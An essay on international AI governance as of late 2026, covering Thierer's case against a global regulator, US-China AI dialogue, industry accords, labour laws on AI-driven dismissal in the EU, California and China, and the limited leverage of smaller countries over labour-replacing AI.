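Thierer (2023) argues in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that controlling AI through a global regulator would be "both unwise and unlikely to work". He wrote the study for the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

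Thierer thinks bans are futile because many countries would never forgo AI while their adversaries were improving theirs. He is describing a prisoner's dilemma, but he offers little evidence that every capable country is in one. If governments are instead in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back as long as the others do, verification could give them the confidence to do so.

His technical argument is that software has no physical form. The number of nuclear weapons fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000, but he says nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to diplomacy, since the weapons are also extremely expensive to build. He doubts cost would limit the spread of software. He cites work showing that some AI research needs only ordinary consumer hardware, and quotes a Brookings scholar who calls data and computing power readily accessible.

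That objection is weak against a cap on the largest training runs, which need thousands of scarce chips. It will probably become stronger if research continues, judging by Scher and colleagues' own figure for improving methods. It is already strong against a limit on replacing workers, because once somebody has trained a model that can do a lawyer's job, others need only a copy of it and a few chips. A treaty that stopped new training would not restrict either.

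Thierer argues that control would be unwise because it would prevent new products, growth, employment and learning by trial and error. He also worries about mass surveillance and hostility between countries. The lost growth would be real, but the argument about employment is less convincing when the product is software that does people's jobs. From the workers' point of view, Hanson's proposal to tax the software instead is a better objection to a ban.

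Thierer recommends constant communication between governments, informal norms, and a network of professional and international bodies, rather than a global regulator. He also wants the United States to match its adversaries' AI capabilities.

### Where the great powers stood in December 2026

American and Chinese policy in late 2026 was much closer to Thierer's recommendations than to MIRI's draft. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange was due by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements.

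On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before their release, but added that the two countries' interests would not always coincide (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

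A promise to keep humans involved in decisions would be hard to verify. An officer who approves a target every ten seconds is involved, but nobody outside the command post can tell how carefully he considers each one. The promise also wouldn't limit how many AI copies either country could use to design weapons or draft contracts.

On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, though he accepted that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management (ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). In September he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). These statements are hard to reconcile with any treaty that would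 let foreign inspectors into American data centres. But he has also agreed to more talks with China on AI within a year than his speeches would suggest.

In late September he and the heads of several AI companies signed a White House accord. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes it as focused mainly on self-regulation. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it faces no penalty *F* beyond embarrassment.

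The companies disagree about whether to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have called for slower development, while Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to continue, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. His November sequel set out principles for legislation, including risk assessments, audits and measures to manage the pace of development (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

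Amodei's proposal could slow the arrival of labour-replacing AI, but it would not limit how many copies of a finished model companies could sell. Companies would find it difficult to agree on such a limit themselves, because an agreement among competitors to restrict sales and keep prices up is normally an illegal cartel. Workers would therefore need governments to impose the limit.

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: AI should do what people want and let them step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and incidents; independent experts should check developers' work; and AI should serve science and medicine but be kept from dangerous users. The leaders' summit is planned for November 2027.

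None of these international initiatives is designed to protect jobs. GCSP lists four dangers on which the major powers are converging: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that escapes its operators' control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, singles out the same four. GCSP argues that governments can cooperate on them because the outcomes would be catastrophic for all of them at once. Unemployment doesn't give them the same shared interest, because a country whose software replaces workers abroad collects the profits.

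An agreement on safety might still help workers later. If governments had already counted the world's chips to prevent a catastrophe, they could use the same records to enforce a cap on the number of AI copies. But the safety agreement could also increase demand for AI. A hospital or law firm that hesitated to use untested AI may buy it once independent experts have declared it safe.

Even a good agreement would have to outlast the leaders who signed it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029. An American treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a president can usually abandon anything less formal, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Chinese leaders would have reason to doubt a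 decades-long American promise, and outsiders know even less about what Xi's successor would do.

### Laws that protect workers

Governments have done more about AI and employment in their own labour laws than in diplomacy. Since 2018, EU data protection law has generally barred companies from letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect a person, which can include dismissal. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, and supporters introduced another version in 2026.

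Rules of this kind determine who makes the decision. They can protect a worker whom faulty software has marked as lazy, but a manager who has read the software's recommendation can still close a department and give its work to AI copies.

Chinese labour law comes closer to protecting the job itself. An employer may dismiss a worker if a major change in objective circumstances makes the contract impossible to perform. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, a company dismissed a man who collected map data after automating his work, and argued that the automation was such a change. The arbitrators ruled the dismissal unlawful because the company had chosen to adopt AI. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about a technology worker who had refused a large pay cut.

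These rulings make replacement more expensive but do not forbid it. An employer in China who dismisses someone unlawfully generally owes two months' wages for each year of service, twice the ordinary severance pay. For a worker with ten years' service, that is 20 months' wages. If an AI copy costs a fifth as much as the worker, the firm recovers the money in 25 months, compared with 12.5 months for ordinary severance. The worker may ask for reinstatement instead, which would delay the firm longer. But a firm that never hires a beginner owes nothing, so the rulings do little for the young people who may already be missing out on jobs.

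The Chinese government also wants firms to use AI. In August 2025 its State Council set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027. The court cases may indicate that Beijing worries about unrest among displaced workers, but they are poor evidence that it would give up labour-replacing AI.

National labour laws also don't bind foreign competitors. A Beijing tribunal can order a Chinese firm to compensate a dismissed map worker, but it has no power over a foreign firm that takes the employer's customers by selling cheaper maps. If Chinese employers began to lose business this way, they would have a strong argument for relaxing the rule. A treaty could prevent that by requiring similar dismissal costs in both countries. Each country would still have to trust the other's courts to enforce them, because foreign inspectors would find dismissals harder to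 check than chips.

### What smaller countries could do

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wants companies to accept certain safety principles as a condition of market access. By the time of a summit in Barbados in late 2026, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call, which sets out these principles, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The EU already has similar legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

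Making market access conditional is a good way to enforce demands that cost companies little. A company that earned 18 per cent of its profits in Europe, in line with the region's share of world output, would accept a testing rule that cost it 2 per cent of its profits. But it would not stop selling AI workers everywhere else to keep its European customers unless many more countries made the same demand.

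The Barbados summit, which Mediafax reports did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, also showed how little many smaller countries have to bargain with. A UN official said there that rich countries had about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries had six. Countries that can't test AI will find it difficult to negotiate over it, though sharing a testing institute would cost each of them much less than running its own.

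A few middle-sized countries have more leverage because they supply parts of the chip industry. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together seriously disrupt anyone's plans for more data centres. So far, some of these suppliers have moved closer to Washington. On 15 November 2026 Japan, South Korea, Britain, India, Singapore and four other countries signed a declaration with the United States on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to ANI. Several of them also rely on American military protection, so they seem unlikely to use their position against an American policy of permitting AI.

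The United States and China would find it much easier to impose an agreement on smaller countries. The United States already requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). It introduced the rule in November 2026 to stop Chinese firms from using American chips in other countries' data centres. A country that fails to get a licence can now turn to China for chips, even if those are scarcer and slower, but it would lose that alternative if China joined an agreement.

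A small country could still use existing or smuggled chips to run some copies of openly available models, but by the earlier estimate, 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of only about 17,500 people. Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. They also warn that an agreement between those two countries without worldwide enforcement would gain only a couple of years before somebody else caught up. In their draft, smaller countries would have little say at first, because only the United States and China would sit on the council.

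Whether smaller countries would benefit depends on what the two great powers gave up themselves. If both capped the number of AI copies at work in their own economies, a call centre in the Philippines would keep more of its American customers. But they might only agree to stop others from training new models, while they kept running their own. The Philippines would then go without the software, and its call centres would still lose American customers.
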